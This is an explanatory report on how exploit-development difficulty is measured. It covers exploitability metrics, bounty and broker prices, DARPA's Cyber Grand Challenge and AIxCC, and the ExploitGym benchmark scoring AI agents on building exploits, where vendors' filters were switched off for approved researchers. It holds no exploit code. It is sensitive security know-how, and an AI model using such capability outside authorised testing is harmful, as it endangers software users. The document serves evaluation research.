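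Suciu and colleagues trained their system on 103,137 vulnerabilities. It updated its estimate of each one's exploitability as people published technical write-ups and code that triggered the bug, rather than fixing a score on the day of disclosure. The existence of such code did not predict exploitability well on its own, since much of it only crashes the target and is hard to develop into a working attack. But details of the code were informative. Its complexity, for example, was a good predictor, because anyone exploiting a bug has to trigger it first.

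The earlier metrics had a precision of 49 per cent at best, while the new method reached 86 per cent. Precision here is the share of bugs flagged as likely to get a functional exploit that did get one. Out of every 100 bugs flagged, 51 were false alarms with the best earlier metric and 14 with the new method. Precision does not measure how many exploitable bugs a method misses, so the error rate among the bugs the new method did not flag could be much higher or lower than 14 per cent.

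That second error rate is hard to measure. Suciu and colleagues point out that a "not exploitable" label may be wrong, because an exploit may exist unpublished or nobody may have tried to write one. ExploitGym has a similar problem, since some of its bugs may be impossible to exploit. The metric's training data also comes from a period when people wrote nearly all exploits. If AI agents can now build exploits for bugs that human experts would have found too tedious to work on, some of the patterns in that data may no longer hold.

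### From 1.4 per cent exploited to 30 per cent exploitable, or more

Estimates of how many bugs are "exploitable" vary widely with the definition. VulnCheck's 1.4 per cent counts only bugs with new evidence of real attacks. That figure and its 1.3 per cent for bugs found with AI are near the bottom of the range. When the Exploitability Index was new, Microsoft wrote that only about 30 per cent of its vulnerabilities ever had exploit code written for them. The highest estimate is 60 to 70 per cent, for ExploitGym's bugs with the standard defences off.

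These figures come from different sets of bugs and different decades, so they can't be compared precisely. But a large gap between them is unsurprising, because researchers have more reasons than attackers to write exploits, including curiosity, bounties and the need to test defences. They therefore write exploits for many bugs that attackers never use. Even researchers ignore many bugs, because the software is obscure or a better bug is available.

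The exploitation rate for AI-found bugs is therefore weak evidence of their quality. Suppose AI agents found 1,000 bugs that all allowed code execution. Attackers might use only a dozen, because they have limited time and the other 988 would offer nothing extra. The rate could also rise without any change in the bugs, if AI made exploits so easy to develop that attackers no longer had to choose among bugs.

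### How long exploits took people to build

The best-known data on human exploit development comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart. They obtained records of 207 zero-day exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group of exploit developers, some of whom had worked for governments. Outsiders almost never see such records, because an exploit's value depends on keeping it secret.

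Once the group had found a vulnerability it could exploit, it took a median of 22 days to build a fully working exploit. About 70 per cent of the exploits for which Ablon and Bogart had development times took a month or less, and almost a third took a week or less, but roughly one in ten took more than 90 days. A standard of 22 days would therefore be much too generous for some bugs and far too strict for others.

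The 22-day median also covers only bugs the developers managed to exploit. If they worked on a bug for two months and gave up, the median leaves out those two months. Suppose they spent 22 days on each of ten bugs and produced exploits for six. The median would still be 22 days, but they would have spent about 37 days per working exploit. An AI benchmark that gives agents every bug in a set, including those that can't be exploited, measures something closer to the time spent per working exploit.

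The group was also atypical, because its members were specialists who chose which bugs to work on and were presumably good at spotting promising ones. Times were measured in calendar days, so a 22-day exploit could have taken one person three weeks or several people a few days between other jobs. The targets were older systems, many with weaker defences than today's.

An AI result from October 2026 is hard to compare with RAND's figures. *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that the security company XBOW used an OpenAI model to build a full-chain exploit for the Chrome browser in six days, and that Google paid XBOW $250,000 for it. A full-chain exploit gets through all of the browser's defences, including its sandbox. Six days is well under RAND's median, and Chrome was probably a harder target than most in the RAND data. But this is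 a single success by specialists in using AI for security work, and there is no record of how long they would have needed without the model.

### Paying for exploits of known bugs: kernelCTF and v8CTF

Most bug bounties reward whoever reports a flaw, so they pay for finding and exploiting together. Google's kernelCTF is more useful for measuring exploitation because entrants can use a bug that someone else found. They start as an ordinary user on a machine running a specified version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. To prove success, they must take over the kernel and read a flag that ordinary users can't access.

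Google's rules list separate rewards for different achievements. The main target is the latest "long-term support" (LTS) kernel. Another target uses the configuration of Container-Optimized OS (COS), a version of Linux that Google runs in its cloud.

| What the entrant shows | Payment |
|---|---|
| A flag from the latest LTS kernel | $21,337 |
| The exploit works in at least 90% of runs | $10,000 extra |
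| The exploit doesn't need a feature that exposes more of the kernel to ordinary users | $20,000 extra |
| The bug had no fix and was not public when the entrant submitted the flag | $20,000 extra |
| A flag from COS | $21,000, or $10,500 if the exploit relies on certain optional features |

Google pays extra for exploits that get past its experimental defences and for new techniques. Google (2023) set the maximum for one submission at $133,337 when it launched kernelCTF in June 2023. The payments in the table total at most $92,337, leaving $41,000 for beating the experimental defences and for novelty.

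In 2026 Google paid $92,337 for an exploit of GhostLock, a bug that had been in Linux for 15 years, according to SecurityWeek's *15-Year-Old Linux Vulnerability ‘GhostLock’ Earns Researchers $92k From Google*. This suggests that the amounts in the table had not changed. The company Nebula Security found the bug with an AI tool, and its exploit reportedly worked 97 per cent of the time, according to Whittaker (2026), in *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*. That rate is well above the threshold for the reliability bonus.

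Only the first submission can claim the main reward for each LTS version, and Google switches to a new version every two to four weeks on average. It also pays only once per vulnerability on each target. Someone with a zero-day can submit the flag with a digital fingerprint of the exploit, which reserves their place without revealing the bug. They must then report the bug to the kernel's developers within seven days. All winners eventually have to publish their exploits, but Google recommends waiting 30 days after the vulnerability becomes public.

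Anand (2026), in *I Missed One TLB Shootdown*, describes how this looks to a hobbyist. Anand, who does not develop exploits professionally, captured a flag using a bug whose fix was already public, but an earlier entrant had taken the slot for that kernel version. The exploit had passed the same test as the earlier one, yet under the published rules it could not earn the main reward. Someone who used payments to measure skill would put the two entrants far apart. (Google makes an exception for new techniques, which can earn a reward even if someone has already exploited the same bug.)

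Google's v8CTF works in a similar way for V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. When it opened in 2023, a valid exploit earned $10,000 if it took less than five minutes on average and succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome’s V8 engine, Google Cloud’s KVM*. SecurityWeek explained that entrants who had also found the bug got this on top of any bounty for reporting it. Google (2023) said it would use the exploits to test new defences early on. Lee and Brumley later used v8CTF bugs in ExploitBench.

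The reliability thresholds for kernelCTF and v8CTF are stricter than a requirement to succeed once in several tries. An exploit that works half the time has about a 94 per cent chance of capturing at least one flag in four tries, so it would probably pass a test that needs only one. The same exploit would earn no reliability bonus from kernelCTF and would not qualify for v8CTF. An agent's success rate is a separate measure, because an agent that succeeds on one attempt in four might still produce an exploit that works every time. Test results have to include both how often the agent produces an exploit and how often the exploit works.

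### Pwn2Own as a price list

Pwn2Own, a contest run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, has perhaps the clearest public price list for exploits. The organisers announce a prize for each target, and entrants have a short time on stage to break into a fully updated version of it using bugs the vendor doesn't know about. The first to succeed against a target gets the full prize. Later winners and entrants whose bug was already known get less.

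The following prizes were among those awarded at the Berlin contest in May 2025.

| Target | What the winner did | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat Linux | Went from ordinary user to administrator | $20,000 |
| Windows 11 | Went from ordinary user to full control | $30,000 |
| Oracle VirtualBox | Broke out of a virtual machine | $40,000 |
| Mozilla Firefox | Ran code in the part of the browser that handles web pages | $50,000 |
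| VMware Workstation | Broke out of a virtual machine | $80,000 |
| Microsoft SharePoint | Took over a server | $100,000 |
| VMware ESXi | Broke out of a virtual machine | $150,000 |

Three of these winners escaped from a virtual machine (a simulated computer that should be sealed off from the real one), but they earned different prizes of $40,000, $80,000 and $150,000. ESXi may well be harder to attack than VirtualBox. It also runs in the data centres of large companies, where an exploit would do much more damage, so the organisers have reason to pay more for one regardless of its difficulty. The $150,000 attack used a single bug, while the $100,000 attack on SharePoint combined two.

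Programmes also pay different amounts for the same kind of work. Taking over Linux from an ordinary account was worth $20,000 in Berlin. A new, reliable exploit could earn $71,337 from kernelCTF's LTS target alone, though kernelCTF requires more, including an exploit that works without a feature many kernel exploits rely on.

### What a price measures besides difficulty

Google's price changes are good evidence that payments don't simply track difficulty. In November 2021, *Paying Leets and Sweets for Linux Kernel privescs and k8s escapes* (Vela, 2021) announced that Google was tripling its rewards for Linux kernel exploits, offering $31,337 for a bug with a fix and $50,337 for an unpatched bug or a new technique, although Linux had not become three times harder to exploit. Google (2022) later explained that it had needed to match researchers' expectations to get their attention. It also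 raised the maximum again, to $91,337.

Another Google programme, kvmCTF, covers KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Google changed the prices before the programme opened in 2024. Help Net Security reported the amounts in the 2023 draft rules, and SecurityWeek reported those offered at launch.

| What the exploit achieves | 2023 draft | 2024 launch |
|---|---|---|
| Full escape from the virtual machine | $99,999 | $250,000 |
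| Writing anywhere in the host machine's memory | $34,999 | $100,000 |
| Reading anywhere in the host machine's memory | $24,999 | $50,000 |
| Crashing the host machine | $14,999 | $20,000 |

The order of prices stayed the same, which suggests that prices are a reasonable guide to which of several results on one target is worth more. But the ratio of a full escape's price to a crash's rose from about seven to more than twelve, although the stages of exploitation were the same. Either set of ratios would be hard to defend as a basis for scoring an AI agent at each stage.

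Brokers offer even more. TechCrunch reported in April 2024 that the broker Crowdfense was offering up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit, 12 times the $250,000 that Google pays for a full chain. The exploits might be identical, but Google wants to fix the bug, after which the exploit is worth little, while a broker's customers want to use it for as long as possible. Ablon and Bogart found that the exploits in their data stayed undiscovered by the public for 6.9 years on average. Part of the $3 million presumably pays the seller for having to keep quiet, and for any need to deal with export rules or accept not knowing who will use the exploit. The $3 million is also an advertised maximum, which may be well above what any seller receives.

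Prices can fall for similar reasons. If many people bring a broker exploits for the same phone, the broker can pay less or stop buying, even if each exploit took months. In May 2020, Zerodium, another broker, announced a pause in buying several types of iPhone exploit because it had received so many.

Prices still give some indication of how hard an exploit is to build. If exploits for a widely used product were easy to build, someone would quickly claim a large standing reward, so a $250,000 reward that goes unclaimed for a year suggests that they are hard to build. An unclaimed small bounty is much weaker evidence, because experts may ignore it if they can earn more elsewhere.

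### BountyBench puts dollar values on AI work

BountyBench, a 2025 benchmark from the Stanford group behind Cybench, uses bounties to score AI agents directly. It contains 25 real software systems and 40 vulnerabilities that had earned bounties of $10 to $30,485. Each vulnerability has three tasks. In "detect", the agent gets the software and has to find a vulnerability. In "exploit", it gets a description of a specific one and has to build a working exploit. In "patch", it has to fix the vulnerability without breaking the software.

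The best scores differed widely between detecting, exploiting and patching bugs. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, running the model o3, had the best detection score, 12.5 per cent, which corresponded to $3,720 in bounties. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the researchers' own harness, had the best exploitation score, 67.5 per cent. Codex CLI had the best patching score, 90 per cent, with either o3 or the smaller o4-mini. These models are long out of date, but the gap between 12.5 and 67.5 per cent still illustrates how much it helps an agent to be told where the bug is.

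The dollar values are harder to interpret. Codex CLI with o4-mini patched 36 of the 40 vulnerabilities, worth $14,422 in total. The largest single bounty was $30,485, so that vulnerability must have been among the four it failed to patch. An agent that patched only that one would have scored 2.5 per cent by count but more than twice Codex CLI's total in dollars. The dollar total gives some indication of economic impact, but with 40 tasks it depends heavily on one or two of them.

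The bounties also don't match the exploit task, because companies paid them to people who had found the bugs, and an agent in this task does not have to find them. Crediting it with the full bounty would be like paying a kernelCTF entrant for discovering a bug that was already public. The bounties are also fixed at what companies paid at the time, which became a problem once AI began to change prices.

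### AI changes the prices

In 2026 Google reduced many of its payments for Chrome bugs. SecurityWeek reported that researchers noted some had fallen to a tenth of their previous size. After a surge in submissions produced with AI, Google also began phasing out bonuses, introduced the year before, for exploits that could read and write arbitrary memory or run code. It kept the $250,000 reward for a full-chain Chrome exploit and raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google expected to pay more in total than the previous year's record $17.1 million, even though individual reports might earn less.

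The pattern fits a market in which AI has made some kinds of bug report plentiful while full exploits for the hardest targets remain scarce. But a 90 per cent cut in the bounty for a Chrome bug does not show that the bug became ten times easier to exploit, because Google was also trying to steer researchers towards the reports it found most useful and to reduce the number its staff had to read. In October 2026 Google went further and paused its bounty programme for open-source software because of a flood of AI submissions (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*).

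Pwn2Own had a similar problem in May 2026, when more people applied to the Berlin contest than it had room for. Satoki Tsuji, who got a place, wrote that the organisers had rejected many participants with working zero-day exploits, according to Security Point Break (2026). The Zero Day Initiative had started using AI agents to filter incoming reports, so that an analyst might look at 20 cases instead of 1,000. Its spokesman Dustin Childs rejected the idea that more reports meant worse ones, and said that advanced researchers were still finding bugs that AI code reviews had missed. If the organisers turn away people with working exploits, the number of successful entries on a target depends on how many places the contest has as well as how hard the target is to exploit.

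Bounties may be more useful for comparing costs than skill, since a company's offer shows roughly what it would pay a person for the same result. OpenAI made such a comparison for the Linux kernel in *A thousand fewer paths to root*. One run of its system cost $1.2 million and produced validated reports and patches for 948 vulnerabilities. That is about $1,270 per vulnerability, or 6 per cent of kernelCTF's basic reward, but kernelCTF pays only for a finished exploit.

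## The Cyber Grand Challenge: machines tested on exploitation before language models

Researchers were trying to automate exploit development well before language models could write code, using programs that relied on logic and search. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, spent several years designing a contest to grade these programs. The final took place in 2016, and the winning machine then competed against human hackers.

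### Exploits as solutions to an equation

In *AEG*, Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011) presented what they called the first complete system for automatic exploit generation. The system searched a program's source code for a memory error and tried to build an exploit from it without human help. David Brumley, one of the four researchers, later co-authored ExploitBench.

AEG ran a program with symbols in place of real input and recorded the conditions that an input had to meet to reach each point in the code, a technique called symbolic execution. When it reached a memory error, it examined how the compiled program laid out its memory and then asked an equation solver for an input $\varepsilon$ such that

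$$\Pi_{bug}(\varepsilon) \wedge \Pi_{exploit}(\varepsilon) = \text{true}$$

The first condition holds if the input makes the program violate memory safety. The second holds if the attacker also gets what they want, which in these experiments was a command prompt on the target. An input that meets only the first condition is a proof of vulnerability, and one that meets both is an exploit. AEG then ran each candidate to check that it worked.

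AEG produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, two of them for bugs that nobody had reported. It took just under two minutes on average and 21 minutes in the slowest case. The group also tried AEG at a 2010 hacking contest, where it solved a challenge in less than a minute after they had reconstructed the source code with another tool and corrected some of that tool's mistakes.

These were simple cases, however. AEG handled only two types of bug, and Avgerinos and colleagues did not try to make its exploits work against standard defences such as address randomisation. Fourteen of the 16 exploits were for attackers who already had access to the machine. For six of them, a person had to tell AEG something about the input to look for.

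The 14 programs came from public lists of known vulnerabilities, and AEG succeeded on all of them, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would succeed on other software. AEG also classified a bug as non-exploitable if the solver found no answer, though this only meant that AEG's small set of techniques did not work. Sean Heelan, who had developed a similar method in 2009, later wrote in his *PhD Thesis* that it worked in some cases where protections were limited but was not a reasonable way to exploit real-world software.

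### Seven machines and a purpose-built operating system

AEG assumed access to source code, but the machines in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge received only compiled programs. Thirty-five teams had registered when DARPA launched the contest (DARPA, 2014). Others entered later, and 28 teams took part in the qualifying round in June 2015, according to *What is Cyber Grand Challenge?* (2016) by LegitBS, the group that ran the DEF CON hacking contest. Seven machines reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The final lasted 96 rounds and just over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, and nobody could help the machines during play.

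The programs ran on DECREE, a simplified operating system that DARPA had built on top of Linux. They could make only seven kinds of request to the operating system, compared with hundreds on Linux. LegitBS's *What is DECREE?* (2016) explains that they could not open files and that, given the same starting conditions and input, they always behaved the same way. The organisers commissioned 82 sets of programs for the final. Each set acted as a small network service and contained at least one deliberate memory error.

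Every machine had to defend a server running the same services as its opponents' servers. In each round, which lasted at least four minutes, it could attack the other six machines and submit patched versions of its own services. A patch took the service offline for one round because the designers wanted to imitate the cost of downtime for a real business. During that round, the other machines received a copy of the patched version to search for remaining bugs.

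### How the referee checked an attack

In the qualifying round, a machine only had to crash a program in a way typical of a serious memory error. The final required one of two stronger proofs. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) describes both from the designers' point of view.

The first kind of proof tested control over the target's processor. The referee and the attacking machine agreed on two numbers before the attack. The machine then had to make the target crash while trying to run an instruction at the address given by the first number, with the second number in one of the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on. An accidental crash would almost never produce both numbers. The designers treated a crash that did as a stand-in for running code on the target.

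For the other kind, the referee filled a page of the target's memory with new random data each time the program started. The attacking machine had to read any four consecutive bytes of the page and send them to the referee for comparison with the original. This stood in for stealing a secret such as a password.

Both proofs show that the attacker has gained a primitive. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) states that scoring did not require arbitrary code execution. But the proofs are much better evidence of exploitability than a crash, and the referee could check them automatically.

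A machine could occasionally pass the check by luck. One machine submitted random guesses at the secret bytes when it had no working attack, and one guess was correct. A page of memory is normally 4,096 bytes, so a random guess would match four consecutive bytes somewhere in it about once in a million tries, too rarely to have much effect on the scores.

### One round, worked through

The referee gave each machine a score for every service in every round and added them all up. DARPA's published formula was

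$$\text{score} = \text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}$$

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched program failed its functional tests or used noticeably more time, memory or disk space than it should. Security was 2 if no opponent proved the service vulnerable in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation rewarded attack. With $N$ machines in the game, a machine that succeeded against $x$ opponents received

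$$1 + \frac{x}{N-1}$$

Suppose seven machines run the same service, and machine A has found an attack that works on three of its six opponents, including B.

| Machine | What happens in the round | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Succeeds against three opponents, but its own patch slows the service | 0.9 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| B | Does nothing, and A attacks it successfully | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
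| C | Does nothing, and nobody attacks it successfully | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | Is offline while it installs a patch | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The best possible score is 4, so machine C gets half of that without doing anything. The example also shows why patching was a gamble. If A keeps attacking, B will earn 1 point per round without a patch. If B patches, it will earn nothing for one round and then 2 points per round, so from the third round on its total will be higher than if it had not patched. If C patches a service that nobody can attack, it loses 2 points.

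The machines therefore had to decide when to leave a program unpatched. Price and colleagues found that the machines proved only 20 of the 82 sets of programs vulnerable, so a machine would have scored more by waiting for a successful attack before patching. Several patched in advance and lost points on services that nobody broke into.

### A winner barely ahead of an idle machine

Mayhem, built by Brumley's company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. DARPA (2016) gave $1 million to Xandra, from the team TECHx, and $750,000 to Mechanical Phish, from the hacking group Shellphish.

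The released data made these results look less impressive. *The Only Winning Move* (fuzzyll, 2016) calculated what a machine would have scored by leaving every program unchanged and attacking nobody.

| Machine | Total score |
|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| Imaginary machine that does nothing | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 |
| Galactica | 247,534 |
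| Jima | 246,437 |
| Crspy | 236,248 |

The idle machine would have come third. Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because data was taking too long to reach it. By fuzzyll's round-by-round figures, Mayhem built its whole lead over the idle machine in the first 40 rounds and scored slightly less than the idle machine would have in the remaining 56.

fuzzyll's estimate may be somewhat generous to the idle machine. Some attacks may have failed only because every opponent had already patched the bug, and those attacks would have worked on a machine that never patched. fuzzyll also thought that the result reflected how hard the problem was and how incomplete the machines were, and did not blame the game's design. That is fair, but it still makes the total score a poor measure of exploitation. A machine that was good at building attacks but clumsy at patching could easily finish below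 one that did neither.

The figure of 20 out of 82 is more informative. DARPA required the programmers to supply a working proof for each bug they planted, so the set contained no impossible cases, unlike ExploitGym. Together, the seven machines proved a vulnerability in 24 per cent of the programs, when 100 per cent was possible. The figure still combines finding a bug with exploiting it, and some machines may have patched bugs before anyone could attack them.

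In the qualifying round, teams found flaws in more than 99 of 131 programs, or about 76 per cent. The figure fell to 24 per cent in the final, probably partly because of the stricter proofs. But the final also had a quarter as many entrants and far less time, and DARPA had asked for harder programs.

### Last place against people

The organisers of DEF CON's capture-the-flag contest invited Mayhem to play that year. The contest began the day after the machines' final and ran for about 48 hours. Mike Walker, who managed the Cyber Grand Challenge for DARPA, said any result other than last place for Mayhem would be shocking.

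Mayhem came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points, according to LegitBS (2016). The team in 14th place had 73,368, less than 2 per cent more, and the winner, PPP, had 113,555. Mayhem was ahead of some human teams at various points in the game. Shellphish, whose machine had finished behind Mayhem, also entered a human team, which came tenth.

LegitBS had rebuilt the human contest around the Cyber Grand Challenge so that a machine could play. Teams attacked and defended DECREE programs, patches went through the same kind of rounds as in the machine contest, and LegitBS (2016) explained beforehand that rivals could download each other's patched programs. Mayhem's developers had spent two years preparing it for this kind of game, while the human teams could make little use of what they knew about ordinary operating systems. LegitBS called the game "a drastic departure" from earlier years and thanked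 the teams for the sacrifices they had made to take part.

So the format probably helped Mayhem. People would have had a larger advantage in a contest on ordinary Linux or Windows software, assuming Mayhem could have competed in one. But the contest lasted 48 hours, which helped the people by giving them plenty of time to study the programs. Walker expected automation to have its best chance in the first few minutes, before anyone had studied them.

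The points don't show how far behind Mayhem was. It scored 63 per cent as much as PPP, but in the machines' own final, a machine that did nothing would have scored 96 per cent as much as the winner. If the human contest also gave points for keeping unbroken services running, much of every team's total came from something other than skill. Mayhem's placing is more reliable evidence, but it supports only the conclusion that in 2016, on a platform designed for machines, the best machine was slightly worse than the weakest of 14 elite human teams.

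### The AI Cyber Challenge: real programs, but no exploits

DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real software. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026) describes how teams built systems that used language models to find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source projects written in C and Java. The organisers planted bugs in the projects so they would know what there was to find. As in the Cyber Grand Challenge, nobody could help the systems during play.

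Teams earned points for finding vulnerabilities, proving that they existed and patching them correctly, with speed and accuracy also counting, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that finished second. The proof was an input that triggered the bug. Under the draft rules, teams also had to identify which sanitizer the input would trigger, according to Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024). Sanitizers are tools that monitor a running program and report errors such as writes outside a buffer. Teams did not have to show that an attacker could gain anything from the bug, so this contest went no further towards a working attack than the 2015 qualifying round had.

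Team Atlanta won the final in August 2025 and received $4 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). CyberScoop reported that the systems found 77 per cent of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 61 per cent, taking 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 unplanted bugs, patching 11 of the 12 in Java projects and none of the 6 in C projects. Nobody knows how many other unplanted bugs the systems missed, so a success rate can be calculated only for the planted ones.

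Computing and language-model fees for the final came to $359,000, including $82,000 for the models. AIxCC put the cost at about $152 per successful task. But a task could be a proof, a patch, an assessment of somebody else's bug report or a bundle of these, so the figure is not comparable with OpenAI's cost per vulnerability in the Linux kernel.

The organisers' goals suggest why they did not ask for exploits. AIxCC's *Request for Comments Scoring and Exemplar Preview v1.0* (2023) states that scoring had to be automatic and that teams should focus on finding vulnerabilities and repairing programs. A full exploit could take weeks to build and would have added little to either task, since an input that triggers a bug is usually enough for a developer to start fixing it. The finalists also released their systems as open source, which would have been harder to justify if those systems had produced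 working attacks on widely used software.

### What DARPA gained from simple programs

The Cyber Grand Challenge could check precisely whether a machine had gained control of a program, but the programs were artificial. AIxCC used real projects but accepted a weaker proof. Neither contest tested whether a machine could build a complete exploit for software that people use.

The earlier contest used DECREE, an operating system invented partly to make sure that the machines worked everything out for themselves. DARPA argued that because DECREE programs resembled no existing software and used no known network protocols, any knowledge a machine used about them had to come from its own analysis. Testers who give language models old contest challenges can't assume that the models' knowledge of them comes only from their own analysis.

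DECREE also made scores repeatable. Price and colleagues wanted a round to give the same result whenever it was run with the same inputs. That was difficult even with such simple programs. They had to control every source of randomness, and timings varied so much on Linux that they moved the contest's own infrastructure to a different operating system. On a real browser or phone, it would have been even harder to tell whether an attack had failed because of a flaw or by chance.

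The programs were useful after the contest too. Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016) proposed them as a standard benchmark because real applications don't come with a complete list of their bugs or with inputs that trigger them. With DECREE programs, a researcher could count the bugs a tool missed as well as the ones it found. Attacks on these programs also could not harm anybody, because the programs ran nowhere else.

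But the simplicity affected the results in ways the designers had not intended. Some programs used so little memory that a patch needing one extra page could reduce the availability score to zero. The organisers padded the programs with unnecessary data and calculations to lessen the penalty. Teams then learned to remove this padding, which a real web server would not have, and use the savings for general-purpose defences. The designers had wanted the machines to repair specific bugs instead.

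The proofs were easier than real attacks as well. The secret data was always at the same address, so a machine never had to find it. Real programs also open files and do several things at once, which makes their behaviour harder to predict and an attack harder to repeat. The Defense Department itself described the contest software as "a simplified version" of everyday code. Success in the Cyber Grand Challenge showed that a machine could take an unfamiliar program, find a memory error and turn it into a useful primitive within minutes or hours, but it was only weak evidence that the same machine could attack a browser.

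The designers' choice was still reasonable in 2016. In guidance republished in LegitBS's *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, DARPA warned people writing the programs that nobody would make progress if they were too hard, and that there would be nothing to measure if they were too easy. The machines could prove only 24 per cent of these small programs vulnerable, so they would probably have scored close to zero on full exploits for real software, leaving the contest unable to rank them.

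## ExploitGym: 898 real bugs and one test of success

Wang and colleagues' benchmark, ExploitGym, contains 898 vulnerabilities from real software, and an agent succeeds on one only if it runs code of its choice on the target. Ten years earlier, DARPA's designers had used artificial programs and accepted less than a full exploit.

Two research groups had planned such a test separately. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), Zhun Wang of UC Berkeley had worked on CyberGym, an earlier benchmark in which agents only have to reproduce known bugs, and that team wanted to test exploitation next. Nico Schiller was already working on a prototype at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany when a CyberGym researcher gave a talk there, and the two groups began working together. The paper also has authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The academics designed the benchmark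 and experiments, while the companies commented on the design, gave access to their models and helped run some of the tests.

### Where the bugs came from

The largest group is 520 bugs in userspace software, meaning programs that run outside the core of the operating system. They come from 161 open-source projects, such as the video tool FFmpeg, that Google fuzzes continuously through its OSS-Fuzz service. Wang and colleagues took most of these bugs from CyberGym and added some that people had found by other means, such as reading the code. The added bugs came without inputs that triggered them, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write one for each and checked the results by hand.

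Another 185 bugs are in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The researchers collected 403 candidates from Chrome's public bug tracker, some reported by people and some by Google's fuzzing system, and kept those they could reproduce. The remaining 193 bugs are in the Linux kernel. Some come from kernelCTF, so people have already exploited them, and others come from syzbot, Google's system for fuzzing the kernel. Every bug in the benchmark already had a fix.

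Fuzzers found many of these bugs, and they report any crash, whether or not an attacker could use it. In the V8 group, agents did better on bugs reported by people, which Wang and colleagues attribute to those bugs being more severe and more clearly exploitable. An attacker who could choose freely would pick a more promising set of bugs.

Wang and colleagues also had to rebuild the programs without sanitizers. Fuzzing versions include these checks, which stop the program at the first memory error, before an exploit can go any further. The researchers removed commands for reading files and running other programs from the V8 test program, and excluded script interpreters that offer such commands by design. With those commands, an agent could have got the flag without exploiting a memory error.

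### What the agent gets, and how it proves success

For each bug, Wang and colleagues give the agent the source code, the compiled program, a written description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent can attack a running copy of the target as often as it likes and reset the copy after a crash. It can download standard software packages but has no other internet access, and it gets no specialist tools for exploit work.

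ExploitGym withholds the patch by default to make the conditions more realistic. Whether it does so is debatable, because an attacker working on an N-day usually has the patch and often lacks an input that triggers the bug. The set-up is closer to the position of a software maintainer who has a crash report from a fuzzer and wants to know how serious the bug is.

The agent proves success by submitting a flag, a secret string like those used in hacking contests. The test system generates a new flag for each target and stores it where the agent can read it only by running code with privileges it should not have. In the kernel tasks, even an agent that becomes administrator inside its own restricted environment can't open the storage device that holds the flag. Because the flag is new each time, a model can't have memorised it.

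But an agent can capture a flag using a different bug from the one it was given, so after each capture an AI judge reads the record of the agent's work and decides which bug it used. The judge is also supposed to reject an agent that merely reproduced a known public exploit.

Wang and colleagues tested two AI judges against human experts on 58 runs. The experts had decided that 30 of the runs used the intended bug and 28 did not. OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-5.5, agreed with them on all 58. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted an exploit of an unrelated bug in the other two.

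These are good results, but a judge that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 58 right. Both judges then scored 313 captured flags and disagreed on 19, so at least one of them was wrong in about 6 per cent of cases. People settled those disagreements.

The two models that Anthropic tested itself, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, had no such backup because only Claude Code judged their runs. Claude Code rejected 69 of Mythos Preview's captured flags. If it wrongly accepted unrelated bugs at the same rate as in the audit, 2 in 28, about five of the model's credited successes should not have counted, which is too few to change its ranking.

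### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well ahead

In the main comparison, each model had one attempt at each bug, lasting up to two hours, with the standard defences turned off. The companies' access programmes for approved security researchers let Wang and colleagues switch off the filters that normally block this kind of work.

| Model | Userspace (of 520) | V8 (of 185) | Linux kernel (of 193) | Total (of 898) |
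|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The models did not all work under the same conditions. Each ran in its own maker's coding tool, except GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, which ran in Anthropic's. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's account of the tests, that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. It is hard to say how much the file helped, but it probably doesn't explain Mythos Preview's tenfold improvement on Opus 4.6.

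The leading models exploited about the same share of V8 bugs as userspace bugs. Mythos Preview exploited 21 per cent of each, GPT-5.5 exploited 14 per cent of the userspace bugs and 15 per cent of the V8 bugs, and GPT-5.4 exploited 7 and 8 per cent. These rates don't support Wang and colleagues' description of V8 as substantially harder than userspace software. The raw counts seem to support it, but the benchmark has nearly three times as many userspace bugs. V8 could still be harder if a larger share of its bugs are exploitable.

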